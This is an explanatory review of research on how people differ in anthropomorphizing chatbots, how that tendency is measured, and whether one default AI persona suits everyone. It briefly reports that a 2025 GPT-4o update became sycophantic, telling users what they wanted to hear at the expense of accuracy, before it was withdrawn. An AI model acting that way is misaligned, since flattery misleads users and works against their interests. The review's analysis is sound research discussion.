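# Individual differences in anthropomorphism and the case against one default AI persona

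## What anthropomorphism and a default persona are

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or a mind, to something that is not human. A driver who complains that the car doesn't want to start is anthropomorphizing, at least mildly, and so is someone who apologizes to a chatbot for asking the same question twice. Some people do this often and with conviction, while others hardly do it at all. Chatbot companies nevertheless tend to start every user with the same friendly character, or default persona. Whether one persona can serve such different people is largely an empirical question, and answering it requires distinguishing several concepts that writers on the subject often confuse.

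The standard definition comes from a 2007 article by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, who also proposed a three-factor theory of when anthropomorphism occurs. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites a review of robotics research in which papers most often gave no definition, and the 2007 one was the next most common. Some papers used the word for the robot's physical shape. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, use "humanlikeness" for what designers build and "anthropomorphism" for what observers infer. Either can occur without the other, since people attribute moods to plain software and may attribute none to a robot with an elaborate face. Observers may also infer different human qualities from the same design. If a robot with eyes backs away from an approaching person,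 one onlooker may think it is frightened and another may think it is polite.

Anthropomorphic tendency is a person's lasting readiness to anthropomorphize across many objects and situations. Perceived human-likeness is how humanlike a person finds a particular chatbot at a particular time. A woman who names her car and attributes motives to her printer may still find her bank's clumsy chatbot mechanical, while a man who does neither may feel that he is talking to somebody after an hour with a fluent chatbot. Researchers measure the two with separate questionnaires.

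In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk for about four minutes with the same chatbot, after telling them it was a chatbot. Almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 25% rated it somewhat or completely machinelike. Each person talked to it only once, so the ratings can't separate lasting differences between people from the effects of the particular conversation.

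### Social behaviour without belief

People can also treat a machine socially without believing it has any human qualities. In the 1990s Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers even while denying that computers deserve it. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described this behaviour as mindless. In the best-known experiment, a desktop computer tutored students, tested them and displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who then evaluated the tutor on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on an index of positive ratings, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5, much as people speak more frankly about a teacher who is not present.

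That comparison rested on about twenty students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 participants and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suggests that the effect belongs to technology that is still new, but concedes that modern participants may have assumed the two machines shared data and so been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still occur with chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues. That is an expectation, and the failed replication makes it unsafe to assume that everyone responds socially to every machine. The original finding still suggests that saying "please" to a chatbot is weak evidence that a person attributes a mind to it.

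### Personas and defaults

A chatbot's persona is its consistent tone, manner and apparent character, as distinct from its abilities. The default persona is the one a user gets without changing any settings. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) traces a persona to developers' choices about the training text, the further training of the model, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, and the public documents that set out the chatbot's intended values and behaviour. The paper criticizes the usual result, a single friendly and helpful assistant, as a narrow selection from what developers could offer.

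The default persona is a rather distinctive character, and a developer who leaves it unchanged has still chosen it for every user. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal activity of language models in their default state with their activity when playing many other roles. Along the main dimension on which the roles differed, the default assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end of the range. On the next nine dimensions, it was much nearer the middle.

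In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, and adds that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". A single default also raises a more serious concern than unmet preferences, because the same manner may help one user and harm another.

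Much of the worry concerns relational personas, which designers make warm, empathetic and socially engaging. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that had a human name, wrote informally, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Those participants rated it about 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than others rated a neutral, factual version. They did not rate it significantly more intelligent or competent, so users too can separate a persona from the abilities behind it.

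### What a persona may affect

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system, whether reported or shown in behaviour. Overreliance is acting on a system's output when it is wrong, or when the user would do better without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use AI advice and argues that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. If a program is right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts every answer will do well and has good reason to trust it, but has not shown that they can catch the five wrong ones.

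People may also rely on AI more than their reported trust would suggest. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were sceptical of AI's competence, especially in mathematics, but relied on it anyway. One explained: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Such interviews show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Oddly, the paper also reports negative correlations within each of its explanation conditions, from −0.17 to −0.35. These results are a strong reason not to infer behaviour from a questionnaire.

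Attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot, and it may be harmless or beneficial. Emotional dependence is a narrower term for feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Someone who looks forward to an evening conversation but isn't upset when the service is down is attached but not dependent.

These outcomes can move in different directions within a single trial, so a study that measures only one of them can miss an effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that varied in how strongly they sought or avoided a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than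 the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Participants' sadness when conversations ended grew, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the versions.

Sadness at the end of a conversation does not amount to emotional dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured emotional dependence separately from loneliness, contact with other people and problematic use. They varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation in a four-week trial of 981 people, and detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

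### Moderation and mediation

The idea that one persona affects people differently has an exact statistical form. A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. Let Y be some outcome. Let H be 1 for a humanlike persona and 0 for a plain one, and let A be 1 for a person with a strong anthropomorphic tendency and 0 for a person with a weak one. Then:

Y = b0 + b1·H + b2·A + b3·(H×A)

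Here b0 is the outcome for people with a weak tendency who use the plain persona, and b1 is the effect of the humanlike persona on them. The coefficient b2 is the difference between people with a strong tendency and people with a weak one when both use the plain persona. The humanlike persona's effect on people with a strong tendency is b1 + b3, so b3 is the difference in its effect between the two groups. Tendency moderates the effect of the persona if b3 is not zero.

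Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose that the percentage of wrong answers that users accept is 10 + 2H + 3A + 4HA:

| Invented figures | Plain persona | Humanlike persona | Added by the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tendency | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Strong tendency | 13% | 19% | 6 points |

If the groups were equal in size, a trial that ignored tendency would show an effect of 4 points, which is not the effect in either group. But the plain persona produces fewer errors in both groups, so on this outcome alone the best policy is a plain default for everyone. Different personas would be justified only if b3 were below −2, so that the humanlike persona reduced errors among people with a strong tendency, or if the humanlike persona had some other benefit, such as making people readier to ask for help, that was worth 2 extra points of error but not 6.

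b3 is also hard to interpret because experimenters can randomly assign personas but not people's tendency to anthropomorphize. If people with a strong tendency are also lonelier, loneliness may cause the effect instead. This matters more for explaining the effect than for predicting who will show it.

A mediator, by contrast, is a variable through which one thing affects another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports results suggesting that a companion chatbot affected users' relations with family and friends through how much they anthropomorphized it. Anthropomorphism can therefore have two roles in an explanation. Phillips and de Visser treat the attribution of human qualities to a system as a likely mediator between its design and a person's response, and the person's tendency to anthropomorphize as something that changes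 the strength of that link.

### The argument against a single default

The case against giving everyone the same persona has four premises:

1. People differ in their readiness to anthropomorphize.
2. These differences change what a persona does to them.
3. The user can choose, or the system can identify, a better-suited persona.
4. Varying the persona does less harm than keeping it uniform.

The argument needs all of these premises, and the easiest to support is that people differ. *Who Sees Human?*, an early paper on the subject, presents a measure of stable individual differences in anthropomorphism that predicts how much people trust an agent and how much it influences them. Correlations like this are the most common evidence in the debate, but they can support only the first two premises, and each only in part. They show that people differ to the extent that the questionnaire captures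 something lasting. They also show that the difference is associated with an outcome, but not that it alters the effect of a persona. If everyone in a study used the same chatbot, H never varied, so the data contain no information about b3. People with a strong tendency to anthropomorphize might accept more wrong answers from any chatbot, warm or plain, and changing the persona would then not change the gap between them and other people.

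Experiments that assign personas come closer. In the second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people in six countries, humanlike design did not raise trust everywhere, and features that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower them in another. These differences show moderation by country, not by individual tendency. Each national comparison also rests on groups of about a hundred, because the 400 people per country were divided among four versions of the chatbot.

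A correlation between people's tendency to anthropomorphize and their outcomes cannot establish that anyone can pick the right persona. Users may pick badly. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will keep liking a relationship-seeking model, so a first-day choice may reflect an appeal that wears off. A system that infers which persona suits a user may also misjudge that user.

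Comparing the harms is harder still, because personalization, which varies a system's behaviour from user to user by choice or by inference, has its own risks, and a shared default can both spread harm widely and make it easier to reverse. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached a vast number of people through one change to a shared default, but OpenAI could also withdraw it for all of them at once. Even if good evidence showed that a warm default harms some users, a developer could respond either by varying the persona or by making the single default plainer for everyone.

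## How a person's tendency to anthropomorphize is measured

Testing whether a persona affects people differently requires a measure of their anthropomorphic tendency that does not depend on the persona. The best-known one is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, or IDAQ, which Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley published in 2010 in *Who Sees Human?*. Respondents answer questions such as "To what extent does the average fish have free will?" on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much). The 15 scored questions combine five mental qualities with three kinds of thing:

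| Quality | Animals | Nature | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Fish | Mountain | Car |
| Intentions | Cows | Wind | Technology in general |
| Emotions | Cheetah | Environment | Television set |
| A mind of its own | Insect | Tree | Computer |
| Consciousness | Reptile | Ocean | Robot |

The score is the sum of the answers and ranges from 0 to 150. There are also 15 control questions about qualities that need no mind, such as how lethargic the average camera is. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* treats these as a measure of how readily someone attributes qualities of any kind. A respondent who tends to choose high numbers will score high on both sets.

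Waytz and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions whose answers rise and fall together. The questions fell into two groups, one about animals and one about everything else. The total score therefore mixes beliefs about animals with beliefs about machines. A person who gives every animal 8 and everything else 0 gets the same total, 40, as a person who gives every animal 0 and everything else 4, but only the second attributes anything humanlike to a computer.

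Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely people's answers to different questions agree. It was 0.87 for the IDAQ in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, 0.80 in the brain study and between 0.72 and 0.76 in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*. These values are good enough for comparing groups. The control questions reached only 0.58 in the brain study, so they correct imperfectly for a habit of giving high answers. Alpha doesn't measure stability over time, since people could answer consistently today and quite differently next month. Waytz and colleagues present the tendency as stable, and the synchronization study describes agreement between repeated sittings as good.

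The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, rates the IDAQ at 69% in its entry *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)*, because the scale meets nine of 13 guidelines on development and reporting. The 2010 paper did not, for example, explain how its authors chose the number of factors or list all the questions they started with. The rating reflects how well they documented their work, so a low score would not mean that the scale is inaccurate.

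Waytz and colleagues found that scores predicted how much moral care people extended to an agent and how much responsibility they placed on it, as well as trust and social influence. These findings make the questionnaire relevant to chatbots, although none of its questions is about a machine that converses. Scores do not predict responses to every object. In *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, 305 people in Germany, Canada and Denmark answered a nine-question version. Their scores accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in how much they anthropomorphized house fronts, which was not statistically significant.

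Researchers also alter the questionnaire, so a person who scores high in one study may not score high in another. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* used a version of the technology questions adapted to robots. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) lists ten questions, one of them printed twice.

### Questions that adults may find irrational

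An adult can shout at a slow computer but deny on a questionnaire that it has a mind of its own. David et al. (2025), in *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, argue that many people take questions about the ocean's consciousness literally and reject them as unreasonable, so low scores may hide real differences. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* similarly argues that the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) requires abstract thought about minds, whereas the rival Anthropomorphism Questionnaire covers everyday thoughts and behaviour. On the latter's 20 items, respondents report, for example, whether they sometimes wonder if their computer slows down on purpose after they shout at it, and whether as children they put stray toys with the others to keep them from feeling lonely. Half of the items concern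 childhood, so they depend on memory.

The psychologists Severson and Lemm simplified the IDAQ for children. Their version has 12 questions, four each on technology, nature and animals, with none about free will. A child hears a question such as "Does a computer think for itself?" and holds up a card with a thumb pointing up or down. A child who answers yes then chooses among bars of increasing height for "a little bit", "a medium amount" or "a lot". Each answer is scored from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot".

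In *Kids See Human Too* (2016), Severson and Lemm gave the adult and child forms of the IDAQ to 304 adults and found them comparable. They gave only the child form to another 350 adults to check that it had the same structure when used alone. Ninety children aged five, seven and nine then took the child form and answered an interviewer's questions about a robot and a puppet. Children with higher scores attributed more lifelike characteristics to inanimate things. The HRI Scale Database's *IDAQ-CF* entry gives the child form a score of 100%, but David et al. think some of its questions, such as whether the ocean knows what it is, remain too abstract.

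David et al. instead had people judge one object in front of them. They replaced "This object has opinions" with "I feel that this object has likes and dislikes", which lets respondents report an impression without claiming to believe it. Five hundred adults looked at a picture of a crocheted toy cactus with humanlike features and rated 13 such statements. For each statement, between 51% and 90% chose the lowest answer. David et al. then reduced the options to no, maybe and yes, and between 53% and 89% of another 420 adults answered no.

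Most adults therefore still scored near the bottom of the scale despite the plainer wording. They may actually attribute very little to a toy cactus, or they may reject concrete statements about its feelings for the same reason they reject abstract ones. Either way, when most people score near zero, the scale can identify the few who anthropomorphize strongly but can hardly distinguish among the rest.

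After testing 120 children aged five to twelve, David et al. kept six statements: that the object has likes and dislikes, needs friends, knows what happens to it, knows right from wrong, can be excited or bored, and can be scared or calm. Total scores could range from 0 to 12, and children averaged 6.6 and adults 1.5. Some participants repeated the test about two weeks later. Agreement between the two sittings was 0.78 for 276 adults on the 13-statement version and 0.60 for 79 children on the six-statement version, where 1 means that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another.

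That is fair stability, but every participant judged the same cactus both times, so the scale may have measured a lasting opinion of one toy rather than a general tendency to anthropomorphize. It also correlated strongly with two older scales, but participants had filled those in while looking at the same picture. David et al. suggest adapting the scale to AI and testing it again. The testing matters because nearly anyone could agree that a chatbot is easy to talk to without attributing a mind to it. Adults agreed with that statement about the cactus more often than any other, though it was discarded from the scale.

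Researchers can also get around people's reluctance by avoiding direct questions. *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* proposes tasks based on affective priming, in which one stimulus influences the reaction to the next, and on recognizing apparent emotions in animals. These tasks may not predict how someone treats a chatbot.

### Ratings of one chatbot

Many chatbot studies measure how people perceive the system they have just used, rather than a lasting tendency to anthropomorphize. Participants often rate the system's experience (the capacity to feel), agency (the capacity to plan and act), consciousness and overall human-likeness, as in the companion chatbot trial by Guingrich and Graziano. Experience and agency come from research on mind perception that, according to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Gray and colleagues popularized in 2007. The ratings can differ, since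 a user may think a chatbot plans very well but feels nothing. They may also miss what users mean by "humanlike". Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that users mention the flow of conversation far more often than consciousness.

These ratings are useful for finding out how a persona comes across, but they are a poor substitute for a trait score. Suppose a user's rating of human-likeness is T + C, where T is the user's lasting tendency to anthropomorphize and C is how well this conversation went. Suppose the user's trust is C + E, where E is everything else that affects trust. If T, C and E are independent and have equal variance, human-likeness and trust will correlate at 0.5 across users because a good conversation raises both, even though the tendency has no effect on trust.

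Anthropomorphism can correlate with trust in a chatbot without causing it. Some people give high ratings to everything, and trusting a chatbot may make it seem more humanlike. The questionnaires can also overlap. Phillips and de Visser point out that one measure of responses to AI agents has subscales for trust and satisfaction, so it will correlate with trust partly because it measures trust.

Measuring the tendency before people use the chatbot removes some of these problems. In *Connect With Me*, participants filled in the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire before spending two weeks with the companion chatbot Replika. They rated Replika every week on a separate scale made up of opposite pairs such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". Their conversations with Replika could not have affected their questionnaire answers, but a habit of giving high ratings could have affected both measures.

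### Do trait scores predict responses to language models?

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants took the IDAQ, watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question they could accept a suggestion from a simulated language model or work out the answer themselves. They did this once with a model that wrote standard American English and once with a model that wrote in their own variety. The ranges below cover both groups and both models:

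| Response to the model | Correlation with IDAQ score | Correlation with accepting suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of social presence | 0.13 to 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.26 |
| Trust | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Satisfaction | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Accepting suggestions | −0.04 to 0.02 | – |

The highest correlation with the IDAQ was 0.20, for social presence, so IDAQ scores accounted for only 4% of the variation in social presence. They accounted for almost none of the variation in behaviour. Participants' trust in the model they had just used was much more closely related to whether they had accepted its suggestions, as one would expect if both trust and acceptance depended on the particular encounter.

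Measurement error can't explain much of this. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, so if both reliabilities are 0.80, a true correlation of 0.25 appears as 0.20. The task may be a better explanation. Basoah and colleagues suggest that brief question-answering gave people little opportunity to anthropomorphize, and the tendency might matter a good deal more after a month of regular conversations. *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023) reports that people's propensity to anthropomorphize did moderate how much mind they attributed to that chatbot. But the IDAQ measures something much closer to attributing a mind to a chatbot than to accepting its suggestions.

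### From describing groups to advising one person

A correlation of 0.20 is useful for describing groups but nearly useless for predicting one person's outcome. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring half of the population will average about 0.32 standard deviations more on the outcome than the other half, which a large study will easily detect. But of 100 people with above-average scores, only about 56 will be above average on the outcome, and guessing would get 50 right. Getting 80 right would take a correlation of about 0.81, four times the highest correlation between the IDAQ and any response in the experiment by Basoah and colleagues.

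The score is also imprecise. With a reliability of 0.80, someone who scores at the average has a 95% chance of having a true tendency between the 19th and 81st percentiles. A reliability of 0.95 would narrow that range to between the 33rd and 67th. Such a questionnaire could identify people at the extremes with some confidence, but most people are near the middle, where small errors would move them from one setting to another. The accuracy needed depends on how much harm a wrong setting could do. A slightly dull tone is a smaller mistake than a warm persona that makes someone accept bad medical advice.

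Even a precise score that predicted outcomes well might not help in choosing a persona, because high scorers might do equally badly with all of them. The score would have to predict how each person's outcome would differ between personas, which is harder to estimate because each person can have a first conversation with only one persona. Researchers could test this by measuring people's tendency to anthropomorphize, assigning personas at random, and deriving a rule for matching personas to scores. The rule would be worth using if it gave new users better results than giving everyone the best single persona.

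## What predicts who sees a chatbot as humanlike

Questionnaire scores predict people's responses to language models only weakly, so researchers have also looked for predictors in people's circumstances, backgrounds and moods. Much of this work starts from the three-factor theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in *On seeing human* (2007). According to the theory, three things determine how much people anthropomorphize:

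- available knowledge about humans ("elicited agent knowledge"), which people apply to things that remind them of a person
- the wish to understand and predict ("effectance motivation"), which grows when something behaves erratically or when a lot depends on what it does next
- the need for social connection ("sociality motivation").

Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that all three vary between situations as well as between people. The same user may therefore find the same chatbot more humanlike on a lonely evening than at work the next morning. Designers can add humanlike cues to a persona but have much less control over how much company their users have.

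### Knowledge about humans

People know more about humans than about anything else, and they tend to reason from that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, distinguishes knowledge of oneself from knowledge of people in general. A user draws on self-knowledge when she suspects that a chatbot is irritated by hearing the same question five times because she hates that herself. Expecting the chatbot to behave like a shop assistant draws on knowledge of people in general. According to the review, the two are hard to tell apart.

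Certain cues bring this knowledge to mind. Phillips and de Visser list a human shape, a voice, gestures and belonging to the observer's own group among the features that lead people to anthropomorphize robots. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research, giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to make people see it as humanlike.

A text chatbot has neither, so its cues must come mostly from the conversation. In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The researchers drew up categories from some of the answers, and a language model then sorted all the answers into them. Conversation flow came up in 32.1% of answers, understanding of the user's perspective in 24.4%, response speed in 22.5% and authenticity in 18.4%. These figures include complaints,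 such as slow replies. Only 8.8% of participants mentioned intelligence and 5.5% empathy, while consciousness, morality, warmth and having a soul each came up in fewer than 0.5% of answers.

Yet 75% of the same participants rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it in the questionnaire. Many were probably agreeing with an idea that had not occurred to them during the conversation. But they also had little reason to think about consciousness, because the conversations were short and covered everyday topics such as food, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to claim human characteristics. Someone who had spent an hour discussing a bereavement with it might describe its humanlike qualities quite differently.

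### The wish to understand and predict

In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of shapes moving around a screen. All but one of the viewers described it as a human drama, in which the shapes had motives and feelings. Heider later argued that the movements look chaotic until the viewer reads intentions into them. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, reviews experiments on this idea, and most of them point the same way:

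- People described moving marbles in terms of intentions more often when they had no control over the magnet that moved them.
- People who expected to meet an unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more than people who expected to meet a predictable one.
- Players in games for money were more likely to think that they faced an intentional opponent, and not a mindless computer, when they lost or received an unfair share.
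- In three studies by Waytz and colleagues, people attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably. Brain regions involved in thinking about other minds were also more active when people judged the unpredictable ones.

Unpredictable machines also differ from predictable ones in other ways, and may be more interesting. Another experiment by the same researchers avoids this problem by changing only people's reason for wanting to understand a robot. The researchers showed participants videos of the robot and paid a randomly chosen group to predict its behaviour. The paid participants anthropomorphized the robot more.

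The group also asked people how often their computers malfunctioned, and those who reported more malfunctions attributed more of a mind to their computers. This result is weaker because people who already think their computer acts out of spite may remember its failures better.

Anthropomorphizing something also makes people feel that they understand it. In one study, participants wrote about four things, including a puppy and a robot, describing two as if they were human and two objectively. They felt better able to predict the two they had humanized. Waytz notes that nobody has shown that anthropomorphizing improves people's actual predictions. A user could likewise feel sure they understand a chatbot while misjudging when it will be wrong.

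The theory implies that an erratic chatbot should seem more humanlike than a consistent one. But none of these experiments used a chatbot, and erratic behaviour could spoil the conversation flow that users often mention. The two effects might cancel out, or one might be stronger for people who badly want to know what the chatbot will do next. That desire may be a lasting trait. In a study with videos of dogs, participants with a strong general desire for control anthropomorphized both a predictable dog and an unpredictable one more than others did.

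### Is it loneliness?

The need for social connection is the best-known part of the theory, partly because its prediction is intuitive. Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*, reported that chronically lonely people attributed more human qualities to gadgets. They also made some participants feel lonely, for instance by telling them they would probably end up alone, and this affected how those participants saw pets and whether they believed in supernatural beings. Further results suggested that a bad mood in general could not explain these effects.

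Later attempts to repeat the correlation have had mixed results. Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, found it again among 178 people, but attachment anxiety, which combines an intense desire for closeness with fear of abandonment, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*, some participants thought and wrote about a person they were close to and trusted, while others did the same for an acquaintance. Everyone then rated four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the bedside table, and those who had thought about someone close anthropomorphized the gadgets less. Attachment avoidance, another form of insecurity in relationships, had no link with anthropomorphism,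 which suggests that actively seeking closeness is what matters.

In the largest test, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 885 Americans after reviewers had approved their plan. They describe the support for the original correlation as weak to none. A sample of that size estimates a correlation to within about 0.07 either way, compared with 0.15 for a sample of 178, so their result deserves more weight than that of Bartz and colleagues. The same data gave more support for a link with the wish to predict and control, since people anthropomorphized gadgets more when they thought them harder to control.

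Chambers (2024), the editor who accepted the report, called it a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*. A reviewer worried that participants' anthropomorphism scores were low, which can hide a real correlation. The reviewer also noted that critics can object to any repeat of an old study, because gadgets from 2008 may no longer suit the purpose, while choosing new ones may mean that the study was not really repeated.

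Experiments that change how connected people feel have also produced conflicting results. Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, describes three Chinese studies by Jianning Dang and Li Liu. In one, 299 adults recalled feeling connected to others, recalled feeling disconnected, or did neither. They then watched a man knock over a robot and judged whether it could think, feel pain or have free will. Participants who had recalled connection anthropomorphized the robot more, whereas Bartz and colleagues found the reverse with gadgets. Those who had recalled disconnection did not differ from the control group. Perhaps people who feel warmly towards others have more sympathy for a robot that has been knocked over than for a gadget such as an alarm clock.

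Dang and Liu propose that feeling connected makes people more interested in social contact, including contact with robots. In another study, they increased participants' interest in robots, and those participants also anthropomorphized robots more. This suggests that wanting contact may predict anthropomorphism better than lacking it. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) already states the theory broadly enough to cover both cases, saying that people anthropomorphize when they have too little connection or when they are more motivated to approach others. That version fits more of the evidence but is harder to refute, because either a lonely group or a contented one could confirm it. Testing it requires measuring loneliness and the wish for company separately in the same people.

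### Three weeks with Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano did so with people who were using a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 adults to text with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants proved this with screenshots, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. The analysis covered the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

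Before anyone knew which task they would get, participants filled in a 20-question loneliness scale and rated how much they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support and company "right now". On days 7, 14 and 21 they answered 22 questions about the human qualities of Replika or the games. The correlations with their answers from day 1 were:

| Measured on day 1 | Task | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Average of the three days |
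|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Replika | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Wish for company | Replika | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Loneliness | Word games | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Wish for company | Word games | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With only 78 participants, these figures are imprecise. The true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.57 for the wish for company, and as high as 0.25 for loneliness. Still, the wish for company was clearly the better predictor, though only for the chatbot. Some participants anthropomorphized the word games, perhaps as opponents, but those who wanted company were no more likely to do so.

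A correlation of 0.40 is large for this field, but it still allows many exceptions. If both measures followed a bell curve and two Replika users were chosen at random, the one who wanted company more on day 1 would also anthropomorphize Replika more about 64% of the time.

#### Effects on social life

Overall, Replika had no detectable effect on loneliness, a general measure of social health, or participants' ratings of how much their task had affected their relationships. The trial was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so smaller effects are possible. Replika was also not especially habit-forming. In a survey four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who responded said they had continued using it after the trial, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players.

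The study's main claim is that anthropomorphism mediates the association between the wish for company and reported social impact. To measure impact, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how harmful or helpful their task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends, then scored how far the answers lay from neutral in either direction. Among Replika users, the path from the wish for company to anthropomorphism was 0.54, and the path from anthropomorphism to reported impact was 0.30. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16, about 57% of the total association. The remaining direct effect was not statistically significant.

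Randomization doesn't support this causal chain, because nobody assigned participants to want company or to anthropomorphize. Participants also rated Replika's human qualities and its impact in the same surveys, so people who were enthusiastic about it could have rated both highly. In the word-game group, the path from anthropomorphism to reported impact was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Attributing a mind to a crossword seems unlikely to change anyone's family life, so part of this association may come from how people answer surveys.

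The reported impacts were mostly good. Users who anthropomorphized Replika more also reported more positive effects, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.71. But anthropomorphism was not significantly related to their scores on the separate measure of social health. The trial therefore supports a link between anthropomorphism and perceived benefits, but not between anthropomorphism and measured changes in users' social lives.

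Guingrich and Graziano also tested the common worry that companion chatbots affect vulnerable people more. They used mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism to sort the Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much impact they reported. A comparison this small can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, so it is weak evidence that vulnerability makes no difference.

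#### Why the model with 20 predictors is less credible

Guingrich and Graziano asked which of 29 characteristics measured on day 1 best predicted how much the 78 Replika users anthropomorphized the chatbot. A model with 20 predictors accounted for 75% of the variation, and a model with six accounted for 35%. The 75% figure is probably a poor guide to how well the larger model would predict anthropomorphism in new users.

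The larger model came from stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables according to how well the result fits the data. It has 20 predictors for 78 people, or fewer than four people per predictor. With that many people, 20 columns of random numbers would on average appear to explain about 26% of the variation. The 75% figure is corrected for the number of predictors, but not for selecting them from 29 candidates based on how well they fit these same people.

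Some results look like the product of such a search. Identifying as lesbian appeared to lower anthropomorphism by 1.13 points, but only about 4% of the original 183 participants, or about seven people in total, identified as gay or lesbian. Participants who believed more strongly that AI can have experiences also appeared to anthropomorphize Replika less, after the model accounted for the other variables.

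The researchers built the smaller model with LASSO, a method that shrinks the estimated effects, many of them to zero. They set the amount of shrinkage by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the participants and testing it on the rest, which penalizes patterns that occur only in a few people. A test on an entirely new sample would be better still.

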